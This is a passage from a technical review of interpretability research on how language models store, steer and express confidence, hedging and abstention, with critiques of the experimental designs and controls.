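where $z_{y^*}$ is the logit of the class the model originally chose and the other nine $z_k$ belong to the alternatives. This score treats a move from "Almost certain" to "Highly likely" much like a move to "No chance". The researchers therefore also converted each class to the middle of its stated range, such as 0.85 for "Highly likely".

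The model might work out its confidence only when asked, or it might do so earlier and store the result. The order of the study's prompt makes it possible to test this. The answer comes first, followed by a newline, the request for a rating, and a final colon, after which the model gives its rating. Since the model can only use earlier tokens, its activations at the newline can't depend on the request.

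The researchers intervened at the newline, at the final colon and, as a control, at the token right after the newline.

| Intervention | Newline | Final colon | Control token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add a direction for high or low confidence | Rating moves, most at layers 21–25 | Rating moves, most at layers 30–35 | No effect |
| Damage the answer's activations, then restore one position | 24.3% of the confidence recovered at layer 25 | Nearly full recovery in late layers | No recovery |
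| Replace the activation with an average | Partial disruption, most at layer 25 | Partial disruption after layer 30 | No effect |
| Swap in the activation from another question | Rating moves towards that question's rating, most at layer 26 | The same, at later layers | No such movement |

The swap is the most informative of these tests because it shows that the newline carries information about confidence itself, not just the content of the answer for the model to evaluate later. Swapping activations between two high-confidence questions changed the rating less than swapping in an activation from a low-confidence question. Recovery at the final colon is less informative because the activation there directly produces the rating.

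To trace the route, the researchers used a shorter prompt that asked for a digit from 0 to 9 and blocked attention between positions. Blocking attention from the final colon to the newline changed the digit in about 21% of trials. Blocking attention from the colon to the question and answer changed it in about 10%, no more than blocking attention to the control token did. This suggests that, when asked for a rating, the model retrieves a stored assessment rather than making a new one from the answer.

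The newline is not the only place where confidence is stored. With the longer prompt, stopping every later token from reading the answer changed the first token of the rating in 70% of trials, and this fell only to 40% when the newline could still read the answer. In Magistral Small, a model that reasons at length before answering, averaging out the newline had no measurable effect. Confidence was also readable from the end of the reasoning, which may have given the model another route. Kumaran and colleagues call stored confidence the dominant pathway in the settings they tested, but the interventions are better evidence that the pathway exists than of how much of the rating it accounts for.

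A linear probe on the newline's activations also suggested that the rating reflects more than the probability of the answer's tokens. Six summaries of those probabilities together explained 10% of the variation in the ratings, and adding the activations explained a further 38%. However, probes could also predict confidence from the control token's activations, where interventions had no effect.

### From a requested rating to a hedge

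The researchers used GPT-4o mini to check that none of the answers, most of which were only a few tokens long, contained hedging. The check rules out the explanation that the steering direction merely represented words like "probably". It also means the experiments didn't test whether the stored confidence affects such words.

Information stored after "Koror" could influence a late hedge, as in "Koror, I think", but not an early one, as in "Probably Koror", because the model has already written "Probably" by then. The researchers also intervened at the last token before the answer and found no effect on the later rating. An early hedge would therefore need a different signal, or the model would have to assess a likely answer before writing it.

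The main experiments also leave open whether the model stores confidence while it writes, because it read an answer supplied in the prompt. Kumaran and colleagues argue that its activations are the same as when it generates the answer, but this holds only if all the preceding text is the same. The prompt that originally produced the answers began with instructions about confidence. The later prompt began with a statement that the model would see a question and its own earlier answer, which may itself encourage an assessment. The experiments show that a confidence signal forms before the request for a rating, but an ordinary chat reply would be a stricter test.

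*Wired for Overconfidence* (2026) traces inflated confidence ratings back through the model by replacing the confidence in the output with a differentiable internal measure. It reports that compact circuits, largely the same across datasets, drive overconfident statements. Weakening these circuits while the model writes freely would show whether they also suppress hedges.

### Answering with a digit or abstaining

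In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (March 2026), Kumaran, Daw and colleagues used an even more restricted format to test whether confidence affects what a model does. Models answered factual questions with four options, numbered 1 to 4, and in the second phase could also choose 5 to abstain. Each reply was a single digit, so one set of next-token probabilities gave both the model's preference among the answers and its tendency to abstain.

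GPT-4o answered 63.7% of the questions correctly when it had to choose an answer. When it could abstain, it abstained 56.6% of the time and answered 69.1% of the remaining questions correctly. If its choices were otherwise unchanged, it would have got about six in ten of the skipped questions right. Its confidence when it had to choose predicted abstention much better than the difficulty of the question did, and it was as likely to abstain as to answer when that confidence was about 77%.

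To test for a causal effect, the researchers steered Gemma 3 27B on 500 questions. The model abstained 28.2% of the time without steering, 66.5% with the strongest steering in the low-confidence direction, and 7.0% with the strongest steering in the high-confidence direction.

This result depends more on the output format than it seems to. The researchers built the direction from questions where the model's best answer had a large or small lead over option 5, using activations from the last token of the prompt, just before the model outputs a digit. The direction could therefore represent a preference for "1 to 4" over "5" as well as confidence in an answer. They balanced the choices among the four answers, which rules out a preference for one particular answer as the explanation, but not a preference against 5.

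Their analysis of how steering works has a similar problem. They attribute 67.1% of its effect to a shift in confidence, defined as

$$M = \Delta \max(C_1, C_2, C_3, C_4) - \Delta C_5 ,$$

where $C_i$ is the rescaled probability of digit $i$ and $\Delta$ is the change caused by steering. The model abstains when $C_5$ is larger than the other four, so $M$ measures the change in the same margin that decides the outcome. A high percentage is almost guaranteed. It shows that steering changed the choice by changing the probabilities of the choices, but not that an earlier sense of confidence was responsible.

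The first phase provides better evidence, because option 5 wasn't available when the researchers measured confidence. They also asked each model for a confidence class in a separate run. In all four models they analysed, that rating helped predict abstention even after they accounted for the token probabilities, although it was worse than those probabilities at telling right answers from wrong ones. The two measures correlated at only about 0.3 to 0.4, so neither can replace the other.

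Probes on Gemma's activations just before its answer explained 39% of the variation in its verbal ratings and 58% of the variation in its token-based confidence. They predicted whether the answer was correct with an AUROC of only 0.59, where 0.5 is chance. The activations there contained much more information about how confident the model would be than about whether it was right. A hedge based on the same information could faithfully express the model's doubt but do little to help a reader judge whether the answer is correct.

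This signal appears before the answer, whereas the earlier finding was that intervening before the answer had no effect on a later rating. But in the multiple-choice task, unlike in open questions about Palau, the model had already read all four candidate answers by that point. The digit for abstention was also the next token.

Abstention also depended heavily on the prompt. In a further phase, the researchers told models to abstain whenever their confidence was below a stated threshold. Gemma rarely abstained with the first wording, so they tried 20 paraphrases and kept the one that produced the most abstentions at a threshold of 100%. Llama 3.1 70B abstained only 4% of the time in the second phase, and they left it out of the analysis. Results from a format that makes a model abstain are therefore a poor guide to how often it would express doubt unprompted.

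A model that can reply only with a digit from 1 to 5 can't hedge. If it has moderate doubt, it must either choose an option or give no answer. Kumaran and colleagues show that confidence is related to this choice. In a free reply, the model could also hedge, as in "Koror, I think". The same internal signal could control both abstention and hedging with different thresholds, but finding the threshold for abstention doesn't reveal the one for hedging.

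### A default "can't answer" pathway

In 2025, researchers at Anthropic used attribution graphs to study abstention in Claude 3.5 Haiku. They gave the model a name it didn't know, Michael Batkin, and asked it to say in one word which sport he plays. The model apologised and said it couldn't find a definitive record of him. The graph shows what led the model to produce "I", the first token of that apology.

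A group of features for being unable to answer promoted this token. Features for assistant chats in general activated the group, which suggests that it is on by default, and features for unfamiliar names activated it further. When the question was about Michael Jordan, features for a known person and a known answer suppressed the group, and the model answered "Basketball".

The researchers tested the pathway by changing these features. Activating the known-answer features for Batkin made the model name a seemingly random sport. Suppressing them for Jordan sometimes made it answer with words such as "Hypothetical" or "Underspecified". The pathway is probably only part of the mechanism, because activating the unfamiliar-name features wasn't enough to make the model abstain about Jordan, and the successful interventions had to be much stronger than the features' normal activity.

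The same features may explain one false answer. Asked to name a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, the model gave the title of a well-known paper that he didn't write. Some of the known-answer features were weakly active, and suppressing them eventually made the model decline to answer. Karpathy's name may have activated them simply because it was familiar. Palau's familiar name could likewise suppress doubt even if the model isn't sure of the capital.

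A first token of "I" is a weak target for studying hedging, because it can begin either an abstention or a hedged answer such as "I think it's tennis". The graph's connection to abstention therefore depends on the meaning of its features and the replies that followed the interventions. Asking for one word also discouraged the model from combining an answer with a hedge.

This default seems to be the opposite of the one in Qwen3-4B, where the model asserts unless certain features override it. The findings don't have to conflict, because they concern different situations. Claude was trained to decline questions about unfamiliar people, and the graph concerns whether it has an answer. The logic stories always supply a candidate answer and test how firmly the model states it. A model could abstain by default when it lacks an answer and use plain wording by default when it has one. Testing both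 prompts on the same model would show whether it does.

### Neurons that flatten the next-token distribution

Older research explains a much more basic kind of uncertainty, the spread of next-token probabilities. In *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models*, Stolfo, Wu and colleagues (2024) studied "entropy neurons" in the final layers of GPT-2, Llama 2 7B and several other models. These neurons make the distribution flatter or sharper while hardly changing which token is most likely.

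They do this through normalisation, a step that rescales the residual stream before the model computes the logits. In simplified form,

$$x = W\,\frac{h}{\sigma(h)} ,$$

where $h$ is the final residual stream with its mean removed, $\sigma(h)$ is its standard deviation, $W$ is the matrix that produces the logits and $x$ is the list of logits. An entropy neuron adds a vector $v$ that $W$ almost ignores, so $Wv \approx 0$. The logits become

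$$x' \approx W\,\frac{h}{\sigma(h + v)} .$$

If the added vector increases the standard deviation, every logit shrinks by the same factor, much as it would at a higher temperature. A method that measures only each neuron's direct contribution to the logits would miss this effect.

Stolfo and colleagues also found token frequency neurons, which shift the model's next-token distribution towards or away from the frequencies of tokens in general text. A model can use these frequencies when it has little other information about the next token, as someone guessing a missing word might choose a common one.

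Researchers gave GPT-2 Small a passage followed by an exact copy, which makes the next token easy to predict. Holding one entropy neuron at its average from the first passage reduced the entropy of the predictions in the copy by up to 70%. The neuron normally keeps the model from becoming too sure that the repetition will continue. The researchers call this "hedging" in the sense of limiting a loss, because the neuron makes correct predictions slightly worse but avoids a very large penalty when a confident prediction is wrong. The text need not express any doubt.

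Such a neuron could still affect a first-token measure of hedging. If it halved all four logits in the table of openings for the Palau reply, the probability of "Probably" would rise from 7.2% to 14.3%, and the logit difference between "Probably" and "The" would go from −2 to −1. With greedy decoding, the reply would still begin with "The", but the neuron could be mistaken for a source of hedging, as could a patch that merely damages the model.

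## What studies of free-form hedging have found

Ji and colleagues scored whole answers rather than single tokens, using Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and Qwen2.5 7B and factual questions from TriviaQA, NQ-Open and PopQA. They used the scores to find a direction in each model's activations that makes its answers sound more or less certain, and then tried to correct overconfident answers by steering along that direction.

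### A direction for expressed uncertainty

The prompt asked for an answer of at most one sentence and told the model to hedge if it was uncertain. A judge model, Llama 3.1 70B, rated several sampled answers to each question, and the average became the question's expressed uncertainty. The researchers then took the questions with the highest and lowest values and recorded the residual stream at the last token of each question. The direction for layer $\ell$ is the difference between the two averages, scaled to a length of 1:

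$$\hat r^{(\ell)} = \frac{1}{|D_u|}\sum_{x \in D_u} h^{(\ell)}(x) - \frac{1}{|D_c|}\sum_{x \in D_c} h^{(\ell)}(x), \qquad r^{(\ell)} = \frac{\hat r^{(\ell)}}{\|\hat r^{(\ell)}\|} .$$

Here $D_u$ is the set of questions with uncertain answers and $D_c$ is the set with certain ones. If each activation had only two numbers and the averages were (4, 1) for $D_u$ and (1, −3) for $D_c$, the difference would be (3, 4). Dividing by its length, 5, would give the direction (0.6, 0.8).

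The model hasn't started its answer at the last token of the question, so the direction can't simply record hedge words in the answer. But the two groups contain different questions, so the direction could partly represent how obscure a question is.

In the middle and later layers, the directions from the three question sets were very similar. Ji and colleagues then steered the models by adding $\alpha r^{(\ell)}$ to the activations at every token. A positive $\alpha$ made the answers sound less certain to the judge, and a negative $\alpha$ more certain. A direction computed from TriviaQA alone also worked on the other two sets.

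Qwen2.5 reacted much less than the other models to the same $\alpha$. The researchers attribute this to its larger activations, which a vector of length 1 changes proportionally less. Kumaran and colleagues reduced this problem in their abstention experiments by scaling each steering vector to 3% of the activations' length at that layer.

This direction may be the signal that a model needs before it begins an answer in order to hedge early, but steering every token doesn't show which position produces the hedge. Steering at the first token of the answer had no effect on the later confidence ratings that Kumaran and colleagues studied, so hedges and later ratings may depend on different signals.

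### How expressed uncertainty relates to semantic entropy

Ji and colleagues measured the model's own uncertainty as semantic entropy over ten sampled answers. The correlation between this measure and expressed uncertainty, averaged over the question sets, was 0.34 for Llama 3.1 8B, 0.28 for Mistral, 0.32 for Qwen2.5 and 0.60 for the larger Llama 3.1 70B.

The correlations behind these averages vary widely. For Llama 3.1 8B, the correlation was 0.59 on TriviaQA but only 0.05 on PopQA, where abstentions were much more common. In one example, a model was asked which TV creatures ate Blue String Pudding, and it answered all ten times that it had no information. Because the replies meant the same thing, their semantic entropy was 0, although they expressed as much doubt as possible. Ji and colleagues recognise this as an artefact of the measure. A study of hedging should leave out such questions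 before calculating the correlation.

The researchers also used the two signals to predict false answers, reasoning that an answer is most suspect when it has high semantic entropy but confident wording. A logistic regression using both signals had the highest AUROC in eight of nine combinations of model and question set, but it improved on the better single signal by at most 4.5 percentage points.

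Part of this improvement may come from abstention. The researchers counted abstentions as not false, so a signal that the model will say "I don't know" helps predict false answers even if it carries no information about hedging. On PopQA, where Qwen2.5 abstained in 37% of its replies, expressed uncertainty alone had an AUROC of 75.7%, compared with 53.4% for semantic entropy alone and 75.4% for both together.

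### Predicting semantic entropy without sampling

Sampling ten answers to every question takes a lot of computation. In *Semantic Entropy Probes*, Kossen, Han and colleagues (2024) trained linear probes to estimate semantic entropy from the activations of a single run. For each training question, they stored the model's activations, sampled ten answers at a temperature of 1 and calculated the answers' semantic entropy. They then divided the questions into high-entropy and low-entropy groups and trained a logistic regression to predict the group from the activations. This training doesn't require knowing the correct answers.

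Probes at the end of the answer predicted the group with an AUROC between 0.7 and 0.95. Probes at the last token of the question did only slightly worse, which means much of the information was present before the model wrote anything. Some of the highest values may be misleading because one dataset, BioASQ, contains many yes-or-no questions. These allow few distinct answers, so a probe could score well just by recognising that type of question.

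A further test makes that explanation less likely for TriviaQA. The researchers gave Llama 2 7B a passage containing the information needed to answer each question. Its accuracy rose from 26% to 78%, and its average semantic entropy fell from 1.84 to 0.50. The probe's estimates also fell, although the probe had not been trained on such passages.

The probes also predicted wrong answers on new datasets better than probes trained directly on correctness, by average margins of 2.2 to 10.5 AUROC points, but not as well as sampling. Kossen and colleagues suggest that uncertainty is easier to find in the activations because it is a property of the model, whereas correctness also depends on the outside world. Like semantic entropy itself, a semantic entropy probe misses consistent mistakes, such as answering "Koror" every time. *Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs*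 (2026) combines an entropy score with a correctness probe in a second small regression.

Ji and colleagues used similar probes to estimate both semantic entropy and expressed uncertainty from the question alone. Compared with sampling, this lowered the AUROC of their error detector for Llama 3.1 8B from 79.7% to 73.5% on TriviaQA and from 66.0% to 57.2% on NQ-Open, with little change on PopQA. They describe the two sets of results as similar, but on NQ-Open the detector lost more than half of its advantage over chance.

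### Steering where the wording is too confident

Adding the same amount of doubt to every answer would make a model hedge on things it knows. Ji and colleagues therefore set the steering strength separately for each question:

$$\alpha(x) = \mathrm{clip}\big(SU_{\text{norm}}(x) - VU(x),\; 0,\; \alpha_{\max}\big),$$

where $SU_{\text{norm}}$ is the semantic entropy divided by its maximum, $VU$ is the expressed uncertainty, and "clip" keeps the result between 0 and a maximum chosen for the model. They applied the steering only when their detector flagged a likely false answer.

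For example, the ten Palau answers have a semantic entropy of 0.90. The maximum for ten answers is $\ln 10 \approx 2.30$, so the normalised value is 0.39. If the model states its answer with an expressed uncertainty of 0.05, the strength is 0.34. If the expressed uncertainty is already 0.45, the strength is 0, because the method can add doubt but cannot remove an unnecessary hedge.

The table shows the results as percentages of all questions, averaged over the three sets. The last column is the total rate of false answers after steering minus the rate of confident false answers. Before steering, almost no false answers were hedged.

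| Model | Confident false answers | Correct answers | Abstentions | Hedged false answers after steering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 32.4 → 22.3 | 48.5 → 46.4 | 19.1 → 27.9 | 3.4 |
| Mistral 7B | 46.9 → 29.1 | 45.3 → 43.4 | 7.8 → 21.2 | 6.3 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 48.1 → 34.6 | 35.7 → 34.9 | 16.2 → 22.1 | 8.5 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 29.7 → 23.5 | 64.1 → 62.9 | 6.1 → 10.1 | 3.5 |

Confident false answers became much rarer in every model, with a small drop in correct answers. But the rate of confident false answers falls whether the model hedges a false answer or gives no answer at all.

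### Better hedging or more abstention

The other columns separate the two. Out of 1,000 questions, Llama 3.1 8B gave 101 fewer confident false answers after steering. It still gave 34 of those false answers, but with a hedge, so the total number of false answers fell by 67. It also gave 21 fewer correct answers. The combined drop of 88 answers matches the 88 additional abstentions.

About a third of the improvement therefore came from hedging and two thirds from abstention. These are net figures, since some individual answers may have changed in other ways. The model learned to do both, since abstentions rose from 19.1%, the total rate of false answers fell from 32.4%, and some of the remaining false answers were hedged.

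Hedging accounted for about 35% of the improvement for Mistral, 56% for Llama 3.1 70B and 63% for Qwen2.5. Its share also varied with the question set. On PopQA, Llama 3.1 8B's confident false answers fell by 12.1 points, but hedging explained only 1.6 of those points, and the model's abstentions rose from 42.8% to 55.8%.

In one of the paper's examples, the same direction produced both behaviours. Asked which river bounds Manhattan besides the Hudson and the East, the model correctly named the Harlem River. At strengths of 0.14 and 0.70, it said it was unsure but still named the river. At 1.4, it said it couldn't verify the name.

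The choice of examples may explain this. For the calibration experiments, the uncertain group contained only questions with an expressed uncertainty of at least 0.9. In the judge's instructions, an answer with three hedges scores only 0.4, while an abstention scores 1.0. The uncertain group was therefore probably mostly abstentions, and the direction may mainly separate abstaining from answering plainly, with hedges appearing at intermediate strengths. Computing a second direction from only hedged and plain answers would test this.

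Abstention may also inflate some of the other results. The average expressed uncertainty of Llama 3.1 8B's incorrect responses rose from 0.49 to 0.61, but if those responses include abstentions, more abstentions could raise the average without any additional hedging.

### A judge at both ends

A judge model selected the examples that defined the direction, and a judge model scored the effect of steering. If the judge responds to some other property, such as apologetic phrasing, the two steps could agree perfectly without measuring uncertainty.

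Ji and colleagues acknowledge this objection. They also computed a direction from examples selected by their similarity to stock phrases instead of by a judge. Steering Llama 3.1 8B along this direction on TriviaQA changed the judge's ratings as expected. Replacing the original judge with Mixtral 8x7B or Qwen2.5 72B gave similar directions.

The agreement between the two methods makes it unlikely that the direction depends on the quirks of one judge. But the stock phrases include abstentions, so the methods could agree because both detect abstention. The final score also came from a judge. Human ratings with a separate label for abstentions would address both problems.

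### Controls for a steering study

Steering can change answers just by disturbing the model, so studies need to compare it with steering in random directions at the same strength. Ji and colleagues made this comparison for Llama 3.1 8B, and the table gives the percentage of confident false answers.

| Question set | No steering | Random vector | Verbal-uncertainty direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 23.3 | 20.1 | 19.0 |
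| NQ-Open | 40.2 | 35.2 | 26.2 |
| PopQA | 33.7 | 28.8 | 21.6 |

On TriviaQA, random vectors produced about three quarters of the reduction. Averaged over the three sets, they produced 4.4 points of the 10.1-point reduction, so less than 6 points are specific to the chosen direction. The comparison doesn't include abstentions or correct answers, so it is unclear how the random vectors helped.

When the researchers used probes instead of sampling to set the steering strength, confident false answers fell only to 22.3% on TriviaQA and 29.7% on PopQA. The random vectors in the table reduced them more on both datasets. The method would need better probes before it could avoid the computation of sampling in practice.

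A study also has to check fluency, because strong steering can damage a reply. *Beyond Multiple Choice* found that steering at high strengths consistently lowered the quality of summaries. Prompting gave weaker control but preserved quality, and combining it with moderate steering gave the best balance. The summaries didn't involve hedging, but incoherent sentences might also make a steered model sound uncertain. It is therefore useful to compare steering with a prompt that asks for hedges, as well as with a random vector.

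Length can distort both the score for hedging and the estimate of uncertainty. In *U-Space*, Braun, Loose and colleagues (2026) measured how well various signals predicted wrong answers from three reasoning models. Output length alone had an AUROC of 68.6%, close to the best methods. When the researchers compared only outputs of similar length, its AUROC fell to 52.4%, hardly better than chance. A steering study can make the same comparison, or add neutral sentences to unsteered replies until they are as long as the steered ones.

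Hedges should be more common on wrong answers than on right ones, so accuracy needs a separate check. *Wrong with Confidence* (2026) measured how often models hedge without being asked to, and found hedges in 24.7% of wrong answers and 11.1% of right ones. The presence and strength of hedging distinguished right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of only 0.56. A steering method that raised both hedging rates equally would add hedges without helping readers tell which answers are wrong.

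Finally, a study should test questions the model can answer reliably, such as those it answers correctly in every sample. In one of Ji and colleagues' examples, the model was asked which horse won the 2013 Grand National. It named Auroras Encore in all four samples shown, but gave different jockeys and finishing times. Those differences raised the semantic entropy to 1.83, and the steered model replied that it lacked real-time data and couldn't give the exact winner. Measuring uncertainty only about the horse would have avoided this mistake.

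### Later tests and reasoning models

Newer work addresses some of these weaknesses, though mostly for behaviours related to hedging. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) compares activations from replies to the same question that express different levels of confidence, then averages the differences over many questions so that obscure topics don't influence the direction. The same design would suit hedging, with several hedged and plain replies to each question.

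*TRAPSBench* (2026) tested a direction for restraint in Qwen3-VL-8B, a model that answers questions about videos. The direction came from activations under a simple prompt but still controlled the model under a different one, which supports the idea that such directions can work across instructions. However, one of the simple prompts told the model to reply "I don't know" when the evidence was insufficient, so the result concerns abstention rather than free-form hedging.

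Researchers can study hedging in much longer text by using reasoning models, which write out their working before they answer. Cheng, Sodagar and colleagues (2026) studied Olmo 3 32B, Qwen 3 32B and a distilled version of DeepSeek R1 in *On the Interplay between Backtracking and Latent Confidence Directions in Reasoning Models*. In about 87% of runs, the model proposed only one distinct answer, though it made around eight proposals per run on average.

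After each proposal, the researchers asked the model to rate its confidence from 0 to 9. For each of five datasets, they computed a direction from the activations behind high and low ratings, and these directions had cosine similarities of at least 0.85 with one another. Prompts that asked for a number up to 100, or for "low", "medium" or "high", produced similar directions.

Steering along the confidence direction changed the ratings and how likely the model was to continue with a word such as "Wait" or "But" instead of accepting its answer. A direction computed from accepted and rejected proposals changed that likelihood about as well, but switching it from negative to positive steering changed the rating by only 0.6 to 1.2 points, compared with 4.3 to 6.1 points for the confidence direction. Confidence seems to be only one of the things that influence whether a model keeps checking its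 answer.

In Cheng and colleagues' experiments, steering towards confidence partway through a run led to about 4 fewer later proposals and 1,300 fewer tokens, while steering towards doubt led to nearly 5 more proposals and about 2,500 more tokens. They also report that steering changed how confidently the proposals were worded, but they mainly measured checking and length.

Hedges are also more common in text written by reasoning models. *Understanding Reasoning in Thinking Language Models via Steering Vectors* (2025) compared five reasoning models with five ordinary ones on 100 tasks. The reasoning models wrote nearly twice as many sentences, and a larger share of those sentences expressed confidence or uncertainty about the reasoning. A study should score the working and the final answer separately, because doubts in the working may not appear in the answer.

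There is much less evidence on long factual answers. Ji and colleagues tested single sentences, and the "long" answers in Kossen and colleagues' work averaged about 100 characters. Applying a single steering strength to a whole biography could add doubt about the person's profession as well as their uncertain year of birth.

### One direction, several directions or a sparse override

Ji and colleagues conclude that a single direction governs expressed uncertainty. Their steering results show that steering along this direction can change the wording, but they don't rule out other directions that can do the same. Any two groups of activations with different averages have a difference-in-means direction, even if many separate mechanisms contribute to the difference.

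Braun and colleagues built separate directions for ambiguity, missing information, conflicting evidence and general uncertainty. For each kind, they collected words expressing doubt and words expressing certainty, and estimated which middle-layer activations would later promote those words. They averaged the directions for the doubt words and for the certainty words, subtracted one average from the other, and adjusted the four resulting directions to be at right angles to one another.

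In the paper's steering examples, models become hesitant even about simple questions. The directions are at right angles because they were constructed that way, so the angles aren't evidence that the model itself separates the four kinds. The directions also started from particular words, so they may partly promote that vocabulary. A more convincing test would check whether steering for ambiguity makes a model ask what the user meant, while steering for missing information makes it hedge.

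A general hedge can warn readers that an answer may be wrong without telling them what information the question lacked. *Wrong with Confidence* included questions that didn't specify which person or thing they referred to. Models hedged 27.3% of their wrong answers to these questions, compared with 22.3% for fully specified ones, a difference that wasn't statistically significant. They stated an assumption or mentioned the missing context in only 5.7% of the answers they attempted.

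*Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (2026) uses a method that could help separate such signals. It divides two confidence directions in Gemma 4 31B into a shared part and the parts that remain, then steers with the remaining parts. If $a$ is a direction for abstention and $b$ one for hedging, both of length 1, the part of $b$ unrelated to $a$ is

$$b_{\perp} = b - (a \cdot b)\,a .$$

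If steering with $b_{\perp}$ still added hedges without adding abstentions, hedging would have a component of its own.

The sparse override in Qwen3-4B, in which a few uncertainty features replace the default plain wording, seems to conflict with the idea of a single direction. But the two can describe the same mechanism. Each transcoder feature adds its own vector $d_i$ to the residual stream, in proportion to its activity. If the average activity of feature $i$ is higher by $\Delta a_i$ when the model hedges, the features together contribute

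$$\sum_i \Delta a_i\, d_i$$

to the difference in means. Twenty features that tend to become active together would therefore produce one direction. Subtracting that direction would cancel some of what they add, which would make the answer sound more certain even if the model had no dedicated certainty features.

Mazzaccara and colleagues say their results confirm the linear dimension found by Ji and colleagues. The results are compatible with it, but the two teams used different models and kinds of questions, and neither compared Mazzaccara's features with Ji's direction. In the control tests, weakening random features had no effect on the logic stories, while random vectors reduced confident false answers.

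The accounts would make different predictions if the features could act separately. One test would boost the 20 features while erasing the component along the verbal-uncertainty direction from every activation, including whatever the features add to it. If the model still hedged, the direction would be only part of the mechanism. Another test would measure the features' activity for different kinds of doubt. If missing knowledge and ambiguity activated them in different proportions, the single direction would be an average over several ways of producing a hedge.
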